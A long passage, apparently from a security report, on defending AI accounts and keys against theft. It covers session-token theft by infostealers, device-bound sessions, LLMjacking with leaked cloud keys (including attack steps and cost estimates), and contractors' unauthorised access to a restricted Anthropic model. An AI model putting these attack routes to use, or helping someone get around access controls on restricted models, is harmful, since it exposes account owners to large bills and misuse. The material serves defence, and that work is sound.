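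A Claude Enterprise cap runs from sign-in, so a thief would on average copy a capped token halfway through its life. Over the same 96 days, the results would look like this:

| Session rule | Average time left when stolen | Tokens unexpired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days, renewed by use | 28 days | 164 (Okta's count) |
| 28-day cap | 14 days | About 82 |
| 14-day cap | 7 days | About 41 |
| 7-day cap | 3.5 days | About 20 |
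| 1-day cap | 12 hours | About 3 |

Even the longest cap would halve the number of usable tokens, and the one-day cap would remove about 98% of them.

However, the estimate describes old logs that criminals passed around for weeks. These caps barely affect a thief who uses a token within an hour of stealing it. Twelve hours is enough to copy years of conversations or run up a large bill. If the malware is still on the computer, it can steal the next token as soon as the owner signs in again.

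Frequent sign-ins also take up the owner's time, though not much with a passkey. A ten-second sign-in on each of 250 working days adds up to about 42 minutes a year. With passwords, people who see sign-in pages all day may also stop checking whether the pages are genuine. A one-day cap on sessions therefore suits staff who have both passkeys and elevated access. Seven days is a reasonable limit for the rest of an organisation, since it would still have made about seven-eighths of the unexpired Claude tokens useless.

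Individuals have less choice over session length. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security shortens sessions for personal ChatGPT accounts, but users cannot set the length separately from the feature's other rules. Signing out after using a borrowed computer also helps, because closing the browser window usually leaves the session open.

### Asking for the passkey again

A service can let an old session answer ordinary questions and still require a fresh sign-in before it allows a sensitive change. A thief with only a session token would then fail when the service asked for the passkey. The most important places for this check are the actions that give a thief longer or wider access:

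- creating an API key or approving a new coding tool
- adding a passkey or changing the account's email address
- exporting all of the owner's conversations
- switching on the reduced refusals of a vetted account

The last of these would be especially useful for OpenAI's approved Codex users, who have a toggle for their extra access. If turning it on required a touch of the hardware key, a thief with a stolen session would get the standard refusals, as long as the owner had left the toggle off.

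Some services skip the check if the user signed in recently, for example within the past hour. Malware can exploit this by waiting for the owner to sign in and copying the session immediately. Asking for the passkey each time removes this weakness, but people will tolerate it only for actions they rarely take. It also doesn't stop a thief from using the model or reading old conversations one by one.

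### IP allowlists and browser encryption

An organisation can sometimes give the AI service a list of the internet addresses its staff use, and the service then rejects requests from any other address. Okta notes that a thief without access to those addresses could not replay even a valid session. A proxy in the same city would not help the thief, because the request has to come from one of the listed addresses.

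The method works best for an office or a server with a fixed address. Staff at home or on the road need to connect through the company's network first, and someone with a personal account may have an address that changes every few days. Malware still running on an employee's computer can also send its requests from that computer's approved address.

Browser makers have tried to prevent the theft itself. In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which encrypts cookies and ties the key to Chrome so that another program cannot simply use Windows to decrypt them. Okta reports that malware developers quickly found ways around it, and Krejsa and Rubín analysed one of these methods in WardenStealer.

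Encrypted cookies can still be stolen because the browser must be able to unlock them to use them. Malware on the same computer can often exploit that ability or read the cookies from memory once the browser has unlocked them. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), who all work at Google, concede that no software alone can reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, a limit that applies to their own company's earlier defence.

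Making the theft harder is still worthwhile. Codex users can keep their login token in the operating system's credential store instead of a plain-text file, and Rubín recommends this wherever a tool offers the choice. Malware that copies a fixed list of files will then miss the token, though a more capable program running as the same user may still be able to extract it.

### Tying a session to one computer

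Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) accept that malware will sometimes steal the cookie and make the stolen copy expire within a short time. Google developed the system as an open web standard, with help from Microsoft. It uses a pair of keys, much as a passkey does, but the browser keeps proving that it has the private key for as long as the session lasts:

1. The user signs in as usual, and the site asks Chrome to start a bound session.
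2. Chrome tells the computer's security chip to create a new pair of keys. On Windows, this chip is the Trusted Platform Module, and nobody can copy the private key out of it.
3. Chrome sends the site the public key, along with a signature that proves it can use the private one.
4. The site stores the public key with the session and gives Chrome a cookie that lasts for only a short time.
5. When the cookie expires, the site sends a new challenge. The chip signs it, and Chrome returns the signature.
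6. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and issues another short-lived cookie.

If the cookie lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies it to another computer can use it for at most that long. The site then requires a signature that only the chip in the account owner's computer can make. Chrome renews the cookie in the background, so the owner notices nothing. DBSC therefore cuts off thieves much sooner than a one-day cap does, without making the owner sign in every day.

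Each session has its own keys, so websites cannot use the keys to track a person across sites. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft among the sessions Google has protected. They give no figure, and nobody outside Google has published a measurement.

### What malware on the device can still do

DBSC protects against someone who copies the cookie to another computer. Malware that stays on the victim's machine can still control the browser directly, or copy each new cookie as Chrome receives it and send it to the thief. It may also be able to get signatures from the chip, since the chip will sign for software on its own computer. The thief never gets the private key, but can use the session for as long as the malware is running.

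Having to send out a new cookie every few minutes makes theft harder for criminals than their usual method. An infostealer that finishes in under a minute may be gone before any security software reacts. One that has to keep running is easier to notice, and the criminals lose access when the owner turns the computer off. They also can't sell the session as a file that will work next month.

Malware already on the device when the user signs in is harder to defend against. To protect privacy, DBSC sends the site only a public key, with no evidence about the device that made it. The site therefore cannot tell whether the private key is really inside a chip, as it could with the kind of attestation that OpenAI requires from its vetted members' hardware keys. Malware could in principle interfere with registration and supply its own key, which the thief could use anywhere.

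As a partial fix, Google is working on a future version that would let a site tie the session to a key it already trusts, such as one on a hardware security key, instead of a new one made at sign-in. Until then, someone who finds an infostealer should remove it before signing in again, because a new session on an infected computer may be no safer than the old one.

### Which AI services use device binding

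Chrome 145 for Windows was the first version to offer DBSC to websites, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. In April 2026, Google said that support for Macs would follow. For DBSC to work, each website also has to add the registration and renewal steps to its own servers.

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Neither users nor administrators can turn it off. The announcement does not mention Gemini, but DBSC presumably protects it too, because people sign in to Gemini with a Google account. If so, thieves may not have been able to use all of the more than 9,000 unexpired Google tokens in Okta's collection, because some might have come from device-bound sessions.

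Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ChatGPT or Claude. Okta, which had taken part in Google's trials, said in September that the technology was still at an early stage.

When a user signs in to Claude through Google, Google can bind its own session to the user's computer, but Claude then issues a separate session token that a thief can copy. Employees who sign in to ChatGPT through their company's system face the same problem. Google plans to extend Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to tie the second session to the same device key as the first, but AI companies would still need to adopt the extension.

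### Proof of possession for coding tools

DBSC works in browsers, but a coding tool that runs in a terminal has no browser cookie to protect. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard for OAuth tokens, uses the same idea. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9449 in 2023.

When the tool signs in, it creates a pair of keys and proves to the service that it holds the private one. The service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. For every later request, the tool signs a short statement that includes the address it is contacting, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service rejects the request if the signature does not match the key whose fingerprint is in the token. A thief who has only the token cannot make that signature, so the stolen token is useless immediately, whereas a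 stolen DBSC cookie works until it expires.

The DPoP standard doesn't require the tool to keep its private key in a security chip. If the tool saves the key in a file beside the token, an infostealer can copy both and make valid signatures on another machine. For example, DPoP would add little protection to a Codex login stored in plain text unless the key was stored somewhere safer. If the key was in the computer's security chip, the thief would have to keep malware running on the victim's machine, as with DBSC.

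Okta recommends DPoP for stolen access tokens but names no AI service that uses it. Until a coding tool supports it, the best protection is a token that expires quickly and grants few permissions. Developers can avoid using the year-long Claude Code token on a laptop when the ordinary login is enough, and can give a Codex access token the shortest lifetime the job allows.

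## Protecting API keys and cloud credentials

A person can confirm a sign-in on their phone, but a program that calls a model may run when nobody is there to confirm it. API keys and cloud access keys therefore need protection other than passkeys.

A developer can also create a key for a test, forget about it and leave it working for years. If the key belongs to a cloud administrator, a thief can use it to switch on AI models that the organisation has never used, so even a company without an AI product can receive an enormous AI bill. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves switched on models this way in several of the break-ins that Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) drew on.

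### From a stolen key to a running model

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for Sysdig in May 2024, describes the attack that gave LLMjacking its name. Thieves broke into a server through a flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied cloud credentials from it. Their software could check whether a credential worked on any of ten AI services, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At this stage it sent only a request that was bound to fail, because the error message showed whether the account could use the model. Sysdig found signs that the thieves planned to sell access through a reverse proxy.

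Several ordinary precautions would have stopped this attack. The flaw had been public since 2021, so an update would have kept the thieves off the server. If the server had held no cloud credentials, they would have had nothing to resell. The test request would have failed if the credentials had lacked permission to call models.

Thieves took up the method quickly. In July 2024, Sysdig saw a tenfold increase in the number of model requests made with stolen access.

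By 2026, attackers were using Amazon's own subscription system to get the models they wanted. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reprints an analysis by FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, of a case that Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, covered in September. Someone had leaked a long-lived AWS key with full administrator rights. The attacker needed only a few steps to turn it into a supply of AI models, and the victim could have blocked each one:

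| Stage | Permission or setting that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| A long-lived administrator key leaked | A ban on such keys, with temporary credentials in their place |
| The attacker created a new user | A rule that only a few named administrators may create users |
| The new user subscribed to AI models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop | A company-wide block on new model subscriptions |
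| The attacker ran the models | A list of approved models, or no permission to run any |
| In similar attacks, the thief often creates a separate long-term Bedrock key as well | A block on creating these keys |

A thief with administrator rights can rewrite an ordinary permission rule inside the account, so such a rule would not have been enough. AWS customers with several accounts can use a service control policy, which limits what anyone in an account may do, including administrators. The policy does not restrict the management account, where the company sets it, so a thief with a leaked administrator key for that account could still do severe damage.

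Google's report draws on attacks that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated in 2026. Attackers most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group also ran a fake sign-up form for a community of AI users. The group told visitors to open the genuine AI service, copy a block of data and paste it into the form. The data contained an access token, which gave the group access to the visitors' accounts without their passwords.

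*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. The sellers pool stolen keys from many victims, so a buyer's requests can continue when one victim cancels a key.

### How quickly thieves find a key

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which Entro, a company that sells protection for machine credentials, deliberately leaked some of its own. Entro's researchers set up a few AWS environments and posted working keys for them on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit forums for developers. They recorded the time, internet address and requested action of every attempt to use a key.

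The first attempt to use a key came 17 minutes after exposure on average, and the fastest came after nine minutes. Most of the traffic came from automated scripts, though some visitors used an ordinary web browser. One visitor checked how much the account had been spending, presumably to judge what it was worth. Another made nine requests to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run a model followed, but all failed because Entro had given the keys strict permissions.

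The 17-minute average is rough because it comes from only a few keys, and some of the early visitors may have been researchers or curious programmers. But Permiso's bait key also attracted someone within minutes, so it is safe to assume that someone will notice a key left overnight on a popular public site.

Attackers can also use AI to search for exposed credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes AI agents that searched GitHub for the secrets applications use to sign in. Agents then used those secrets to act inside the organisations that owned the applications.

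GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searches code that people publish on GitHub. GitGuardian reports elsewhere that leaks of all kinds grew by 34% to about 28.6 million, so AI credentials were still under 5% of the total. Part of the growth comes from new programmers. More than half of the people who published code on GitHub in 2025 were doing it for the first time.

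Many leaked keys keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) searched a copy of 224 million public code projects collected in August 2025. In July 2026, the researchers tested the credentials they had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The copy held only the current version of each project's main branch, so the search missed keys that developers had deleted from the code but not cancelled.

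GitGuardian's and Truffle's totals measure different things. GitGuardian counts new leaks during a year, and some of those keys may have stopped working since. Truffle counts only keys that still work, but it includes every kind of service, and most of those keys probably have nothing to do with AI. Jungco (2026), in *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee*, reports a smaller count from Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, where researchers found 26,400 working cloud and AI keys, including some for the AI company DeepSeek. Keys also leak without appearing in public code, and Okta's infostealer data includes some that work.

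### What a stolen key can cost

The best-known estimate of the cost is Sysdig's figure of $46,080 a day. AI providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text and has nothing to do with sign-in tokens. Sysdig used 2024 prices for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, on Amazon Bedrock:

1. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 if the customer sent them and $0.024 if the model wrote them. Sysdig took the average, $0.016.
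2. Amazon's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, which would cost $8.
3. A thief who filled the quota in four of Amazon's regions at once would spend $32 a minute.
4. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the daily total is $46,080.

This worst case assumes that the thief fills the quota in every region every minute of the day, that nobody interferes, and that the model writes as much text as it reads. In a long chat, the model reads far more than it writes, because software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, the daily cost would fall to $27,648.

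But a victim can lose more than this worst case if the thief uses a more expensive model or the account has a larger quota. Fortinet cites an estimate of over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a later and more expensive model. Google has seen actual charges above $100,000 in a day, and one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

Sysdig's method is easy to update for a new price. Its hypothetical thief uses 2.88 billion tokens a day, so each dollar in the average price of a million tokens adds $2,880 to the daily bill. For the newest models, which people often run as agents for hours, an agent's hourly cost may be more useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's network test, the median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 and the median length was 15.4 hours. That is about $11 an hour, or $262 a day for one agent running continuously. A thief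 would need about 176 such agents to match Sysdig's $46,080 a day, and about 380 to spend $100,000 a day. Someone reselling access to hundreds of customers could plausibly run either number.

Okta lists three actual losses. The table shows how long each would take at two daily rates, and how many GPT-6.2 Astra agents would run up the same bill in a month:

| Loss listed by Okta | Time at $46,080 a day | Time at $100,000 a day | Agents running for 30 days |
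|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 13 hours | 6 hours | 3 |
| $600,000 | 13 days | 6 days | 76 |
| Nearly $1 million | 3 weeks | 10 days | 127 |

Okta doesn't report how long any of the thefts lasted, so the software architect's $25,000 bill could have come from a single night or from three agents running unnoticed for a month. These losses also aren't typical, because a company that loses $300 has little reason to tell a security researcher.

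Google also reports that a victim lost almost $1 million, possibly in the same incident as Okta's. In Google's case, a service sent its customers' requests through the victim's account and charged them about $60 a month for unlimited use. At that price, the service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to cover the victim's bill.

### Removing long-lived keys

The first control is to have fewer keys that can leak. A program running on a cloud company's servers often doesn't need a stored key. The cloud company knows which server the program is on, and can give the program a temporary credential for the role its owner has assigned. The program requests another when that one expires. The developer has no key to paste into the code, and an old credential found in a log file will usually have expired.

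A short life helps less when the thief is quick. Suppose a credential leaks as soon as someone creates it, a thief finds it 17 minutes later and spends $32 a minute, as in Sysdig's estimate:

| Lifetime of the credential | Time the thief can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 43 minutes | $1,376 |
| 12 hours | 11 hours 43 minutes | $22,496 |
| No expiry | Until someone cancels it | $46,080 a day |

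Amazon's short-term Bedrock keys last up to 12 hours. That would be a great improvement on a key that has been public for two years, but a thief can still run up a bill close to the software architect's in 12 hours. Temporary credentials also don't help much if the thief controls the server, as in Sysdig's first case, because the thief can keep requesting new ones.

Some programs run outside the cloud, and some AI services offer only API keys. For applications that people sign in to, Okta recommends OAuth instead of a stored key. When a key is the only choice, the owner can at least give it an expiry date and keep it in a secrets manager, a protected store that the program fetches the key from at startup.

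### Narrowing what a key can do

Strict permissions blocked every attempt to run a model in Entro's test, which is good evidence for using them. A key for a customer-service chatbot needs permission only to call one model, not to create users, change quotas, subscribe to new models or turn off the prompt log.

Credentials with limited permissions can still give an attacker a way to gain more. On 28 November 2025, an attacker found test credentials in a public storage folder and had full control of a company's AWS account eight minutes later, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. The credentials belonged to a user with limited permissions, but HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* explains that this user could change the code of a small program that ran with greater permissions. The attacker made the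 program create administrator keys, then used the company's AI models.

An owner needs to check what a key can reach indirectly. Permission to edit a powerful program gives nearly the same access as the program's own permissions. Google found attackers using similar methods, such as using the right to issue temporary credentials for a more powerful identity. Other attackers took over employees' cloud credentials and used them to create new access keys, which let them avoid the second factor that employees need at sign-in.

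Some organisations send all their AI requests through a gateway, a program that holds the keys for several AI services. Developers then never handle the keys, and the company can set rules for every request in one place. But a thief who breaks into the gateway may get all the keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers consider gateways attractive targets for this reason, and Google has warned of attacks on flaws in such software. A gateway makes sense for a company that will update and monitor it closely, but a small team with two keys may be safer without one.

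### Restricting networks and models

The IP allowlists that limit stolen sessions can also protect keys. In June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed someone using a long-term AWS key from an IP address in Vietnam, although the key's user had mostly connected from Amazon addresses. SiliconANGLE reports that whoever was using the key tried and failed to list and run AI models, then tried to create a new user. A rule that accepted the key only from its owner's usual addresses would have blocked all of these requests.

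A rule that limits which IP addresses can use a key should list the company's own addresses rather than all of Amazon's, because a thief can rent an Amazon server in a few minutes. Such a rule can't be used for a key inside a phone app or a web page, because requests come from every customer's address. Anyone can also extract a key stored there, so the key should stay on the company's server, and the app should send its requests to that server.

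Google also advises customers to restrict each key to particular models. If a product uses a small, inexpensive model, the owner can block the expensive ones that resellers' customers want. This reduces misuse as well as cost, because the thief gets a less capable model. Limiting a key to one region also helps, because the thief can use only that region's quota. The thief Sysdig described would have had one quota instead of four, and the estimated daily cost would have fallen to $11,520.

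These restrictions also have to cover models the company has never turned on. Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

### Spending limits and alerts

A spending alert notifies the owner when the bill passes a set amount but leaves the key working, while a hard limit makes the service refuse further requests. Providers may use words such as "budget" for either, so the owner should check whether requests stop at the set amount, ideally by setting a very low amount on a test project.

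Suppose an owner sets a spending threshold of $1,000, and a thief starts spending $100,000 a day, or about $4,200 an hour. The bill passes the threshold after 14 minutes. If the service only sends an email at two in the morning and the owner reads it at nine, the bill will be about $30,000 by then. A hard limit would keep the bill near $1,000, though it may not stop at exactly that amount because the service has to add up the charges before it can act on them. If it did so once an hour, the thief could spend up to another $4,200.

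A quota on tokens per minute has no such delay. Sysdig assumed in its estimate that the owner had left Amazon's initial quota in place. A company that needed only 20,000 tokens a minute in each region could have lowered the quota from 500,000 to that level, which would have reduced the most a thief could spend from $46,080 a day to about $1,840.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let users set usage caps on keys, according to Okta. A cap is only useful if a thief can't change it. An ordinary API key usually can't be used to change billing settings, but a thief with a cloud administrator's credentials may be able to raise the cap or create a new project without one. Google describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived identities while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

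Hard limits can also hurt the owner. A thief who uses up the month's allowance in an hour shuts down the owner's product for the rest of the month, and Sysdig notes that filling a quota has the same effect. A hospital or an emergency service might reasonably prefer an alert, with someone on call to read it, to a hard limit. Most companies can reduce the problem by giving each product its own key and limit, so that a key leaked from an experiment doesn't shut down customer service.

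A spending cap limits cost much better than it limits misuse, because the cost grows with every request while much of the harm may come from the first few. With a $1,000 cap, a thief could still make five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the network test, though the Institute had turned off safeguards that would apply to an ordinary key. Lowering the cap to $200 would cut the maximum bill by 80% but still allow one run. A cap is also weak protection against the misuse in the Storm-2139 case, since a sexual image of a real person harms her however little it cost to make. To limit misuse, an owner has to control which models the key can call and who can use it.

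### Scanning and rotation

The remaining controls deal with keys that leak anyway. GitHub's push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a credential GitHub recognises. Truffle found that this roughly halves the rate at which recognised types of credentials reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials Truffle found were of types that push protection doesn't recognise. GitGuardian says keys from newer vendors are especially likely to get through, which is a particular problem for AI because new companies appear all the time.

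A company can add its own scanner with rules for every AI service it uses. The scanner should also cover private code, chat messages and shared documents, because a thief who gets into one of these can search it for keys. Scanning before publication is much more useful than scanning afterwards, because if thieves take 17 minutes to try a key, a nightly scan will usually find the key too late.

A quick warning about a leaked key helps only if someone then cancels the key. Deleting it from the code is not enough, because anyone who has copied it can still use it. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails in 2025 to people who had just published a credential, but Truffle's half a million working keys suggest that many owners ignore such warnings or never see them. Entro recommends cancelling leaked keys automatically. This can break a working product, but if the key gives access to expensive models,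 a few hours of downtime will often cost less than the theft.

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone knows of a leak. If the owners in Truffle's study had replaced their keys every 90 days, nearly all of them would have been useless long before the researchers tested them. Scheduled rotation does almost nothing against a thief who uses a leaked key within minutes, and it doesn't remove anything the thief has created. In Fortinet's case, the thief could have kept running models through the new user account after the company replaced the leaked key.

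Rotation is also the control people most often put off, because they aren't sure which programs still use the old key. Giving each program its own key solves much of this problem. The owner can then create a new key, switch that program over, check that the old key is no longer being used, and cancel it.

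## Controlling access held by contractors and partners

A laboratory that restricts a model to approved organisations still depends on people it does not employ. Each partner decides which of its staff may use the model, sets up their computers and closes their accounts when they leave. Some workers at the laboratory's suppliers, such as firms that test models or rate their answers, can also access a model before any customer does. In April 2026, a small group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's most restricted model on the day the company announced it.

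### From fifty organisations to thousands of people

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April along with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 named partners, excluding Anthropic, plus about 40 other organisations, which probably explains why some reports gave the total as 40 and others as 50.

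*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access and said a leak was "bound to happen". Some invented figures show why he may be right. If each user has one chance in 10,000 of losing or lending their access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 5,000 users. With 20,000 users, as 200 partners of the same size would have, it is about 86%. Cutting each person's risk to a tenth would reduce that 86% to 18%.

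The list of partners also leaves out the laboratory's suppliers, whose test environments may have weaker safeguards than the public product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The gap lasted eleven months, according to the summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An ordinary contractor's login there therefore gave elevated access, and Anthropic admitted that its previous risk report had not considered these platforms.

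Outside testers may also run a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a supplier's misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet with their safeguards off. No login was stolen in that case, but anyone who stole one to such an environment could use a model that refuses few requests.

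### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By 2 April it had confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers had got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web (2026).

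On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since launch day. Longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explain how. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly by running bots that search GitHub and other sites for details companies have left exposed. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The Mercor breach had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of other models. The group used it to guess correctly where Mythos was, and the member's contractor access worked there.

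The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access. Its account of what it did with the model is harder to check. Bloomberg's source said that the members wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and had built simple websites instead of asking about hacking, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. The source had an obvious reason to describe the use as harmless. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

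At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* describes the environment as a development system for outside suppliers, separate from the systems paying customers use.

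### What Anthropic later reported

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August probably contains the outcome of the investigation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained available for several weeks.

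The month, the model and the involvement of contractors match Bloomberg's story, and a reporter's request for comment could have been the tip. But The Next Web's account of the risk report does not mention the Discord group, and some details differ. Bloomberg described a lucky guess at a location and one contractor who evaluated models, while Anthropic described a key obtained through a flaw and several data-labellers. Both accounts could describe one incident, since a guessed location may be useless without a key that works there. They could also describe separate incidents, in which case contractors got into the same restricted model in two ways at about the same time.

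### Stolen credentials or an insider

News reports disagreed about how the group got the contractor's access. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, says in *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) that the contractor's credentials were compromised, which suggests theft. Tom's Hardware instead describes a worker who used their own access and then let colleagues use the model.

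Several other reports are consistent with the group either stealing credentials or being offered them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* both say that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) points to shared accounts and API keys at suppliers, in which case several people may have openly used the same login.

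The insider reading has better support. Bloomberg's source appears to have been the contractor, who spoke of having permission to use Anthropic's models and did not complain of a theft. If so, the account was lent rather than taken over. The access was still unauthorised, since only Anthropic could decide who used Mythos. The account given in August also attributes the access to insiders but adds that they obtained a key they should not have had, so both readings may be partly right.

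### Which controls would have mattered

The table compares six controls under the two readings and the version in Anthropic's August report. It assumes that Anthropic had not approved the contractors to use Mythos.

| Control | Outsider stole a contractor's login | Contractor used and shared their own login | Contractors obtained an API key through a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate permission for each model | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the key has the same limits |
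| Named accounts, one per person | Lets Anthropic close the right account | Discourages sharing, because requests lead back to the contractor | Little help unless each key belongs to a named person |
| Managed devices, which the employer controls | Stops the thief from using another computer | Makes sharing harder, but the contractor can still use the model | Little help unless the service also checks where requests come from |
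| Access that expires | Limits how long the thief has | Little help while the contractor can renew it | Ends the misuse when the key expires |
| Logs the laboratory can see | Reveal that the account is using Mythos | The same | Reveal that the key is calling Mythos |
| Prompt removal of leavers | No help if the contractor still works there | Helps only if the contractor's work had ended | The same |

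A separate permission for each model is the only control that could have prevented the misuse in all three cases. Kyars (2026) argues in *Mythos* that a well-designed system refuses anyone without permission, even if they know where the model is, so the guessable location was not the real failure. In his view, Anthropic seems to have tied permission too loosely to the supplier's environment, so a login meant for one model also worked for others. Kyars worked from public reports, and the August account suggests a different weakness. If a flaw gave contractors a key with wide permissions, Anthropic would have had to limit what any key from that environment could do, because limits on the contractors' own accounts would not have helped.

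Logs could have shortened the misuse from weeks to hours, though they would not have kept the group out. The group avoided hacking prompts, so a monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would probably have missed it. A much simpler monitor that raised an alert whenever an account used a model outside its assigned work could have caught it. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security adviser Summer Fowler recommends logs that record which model someone used and why, as well as who got in. Her colleague Jake Williams thought that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic implied, it was irresponsible not to have excellent detection around it.

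Partners may not want a laboratory to keep their prompts, which can contain private code or details of unfixed flaws. The alert about assigned work requires only the account, the model and the time. For misuse that shows up only in the text, Anthropic has introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with a promise not to retain customers' data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

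It is unclear whether revoking access promptly when contractors leave would have helped. The Next Web describes the contractor as a current employee, but Bloomberg wrote that the access came from a company for which the person "performed contract work", which could mean the job had finished. Laboratories usually depend on the supplier to tell them when someone leaves, so it is useful to set an expiry date on each assignment that ends access even if the supplier forgets.

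Shared logins make it harder to tell from the logs who did what, and they weaken most other controls. If six testers share an account and one leaves, that person keeps access until the password is changed. People often share accounts because their employer bought too few or because a new one takes a week to arrive. Giving every tester an account on the first day of a project would prevent most innocent sharing and make any that remained more suspicious.

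### What identity checks establish

An identity check would probably not have stopped the contractor. If the contractor was an insider, they were a real worker with permission and could have passed the check by showing a passport. A check at enrolment establishes only who opened the account, not who is using it a month later or whether their employer assigned the work they are doing.

In its May description of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI said that broader access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have authorisation. A government ID helps establish only who the user is. A skilled researcher with a clean record can still point the model at someone else's server.

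Another limit became clear in June, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Anthropic found it too difficult to restrict use by nationality alone. It disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A passport check could have recorded the nationality of each new individual customer, but when the customer is a company, the laboratory may know the company well and still know very little about the employee using the account.

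Providers can repeat the identity check, for instance by asking for a live photo before someone switches on a restricted model. That would catch someone using a stolen account and might deter people from lending theirs, though a lender could pass the check and then let someone else take over. Daily checks would annoy honest users, so repeating the check makes most sense for rare actions.

### Who checks a company's word

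Many employees use single sign-on to reach outside services. They sign in once to their employer's system, which then confirms their identity to those services. OpenAI requires vetted individuals to secure their own accounts, but an organisation can instead attest that its single sign-on resists phishing. This attestation is only a statement by the organisation, unlike a hardware key's attestation, which is signed evidence that OpenAI's software can check.

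| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID at enrolment | A particular person opened the account | Whether that person is using it now |
| Hardware key at sign-in | Someone had the registered key | Whether the owner lent it, or a thief took the session afterwards |
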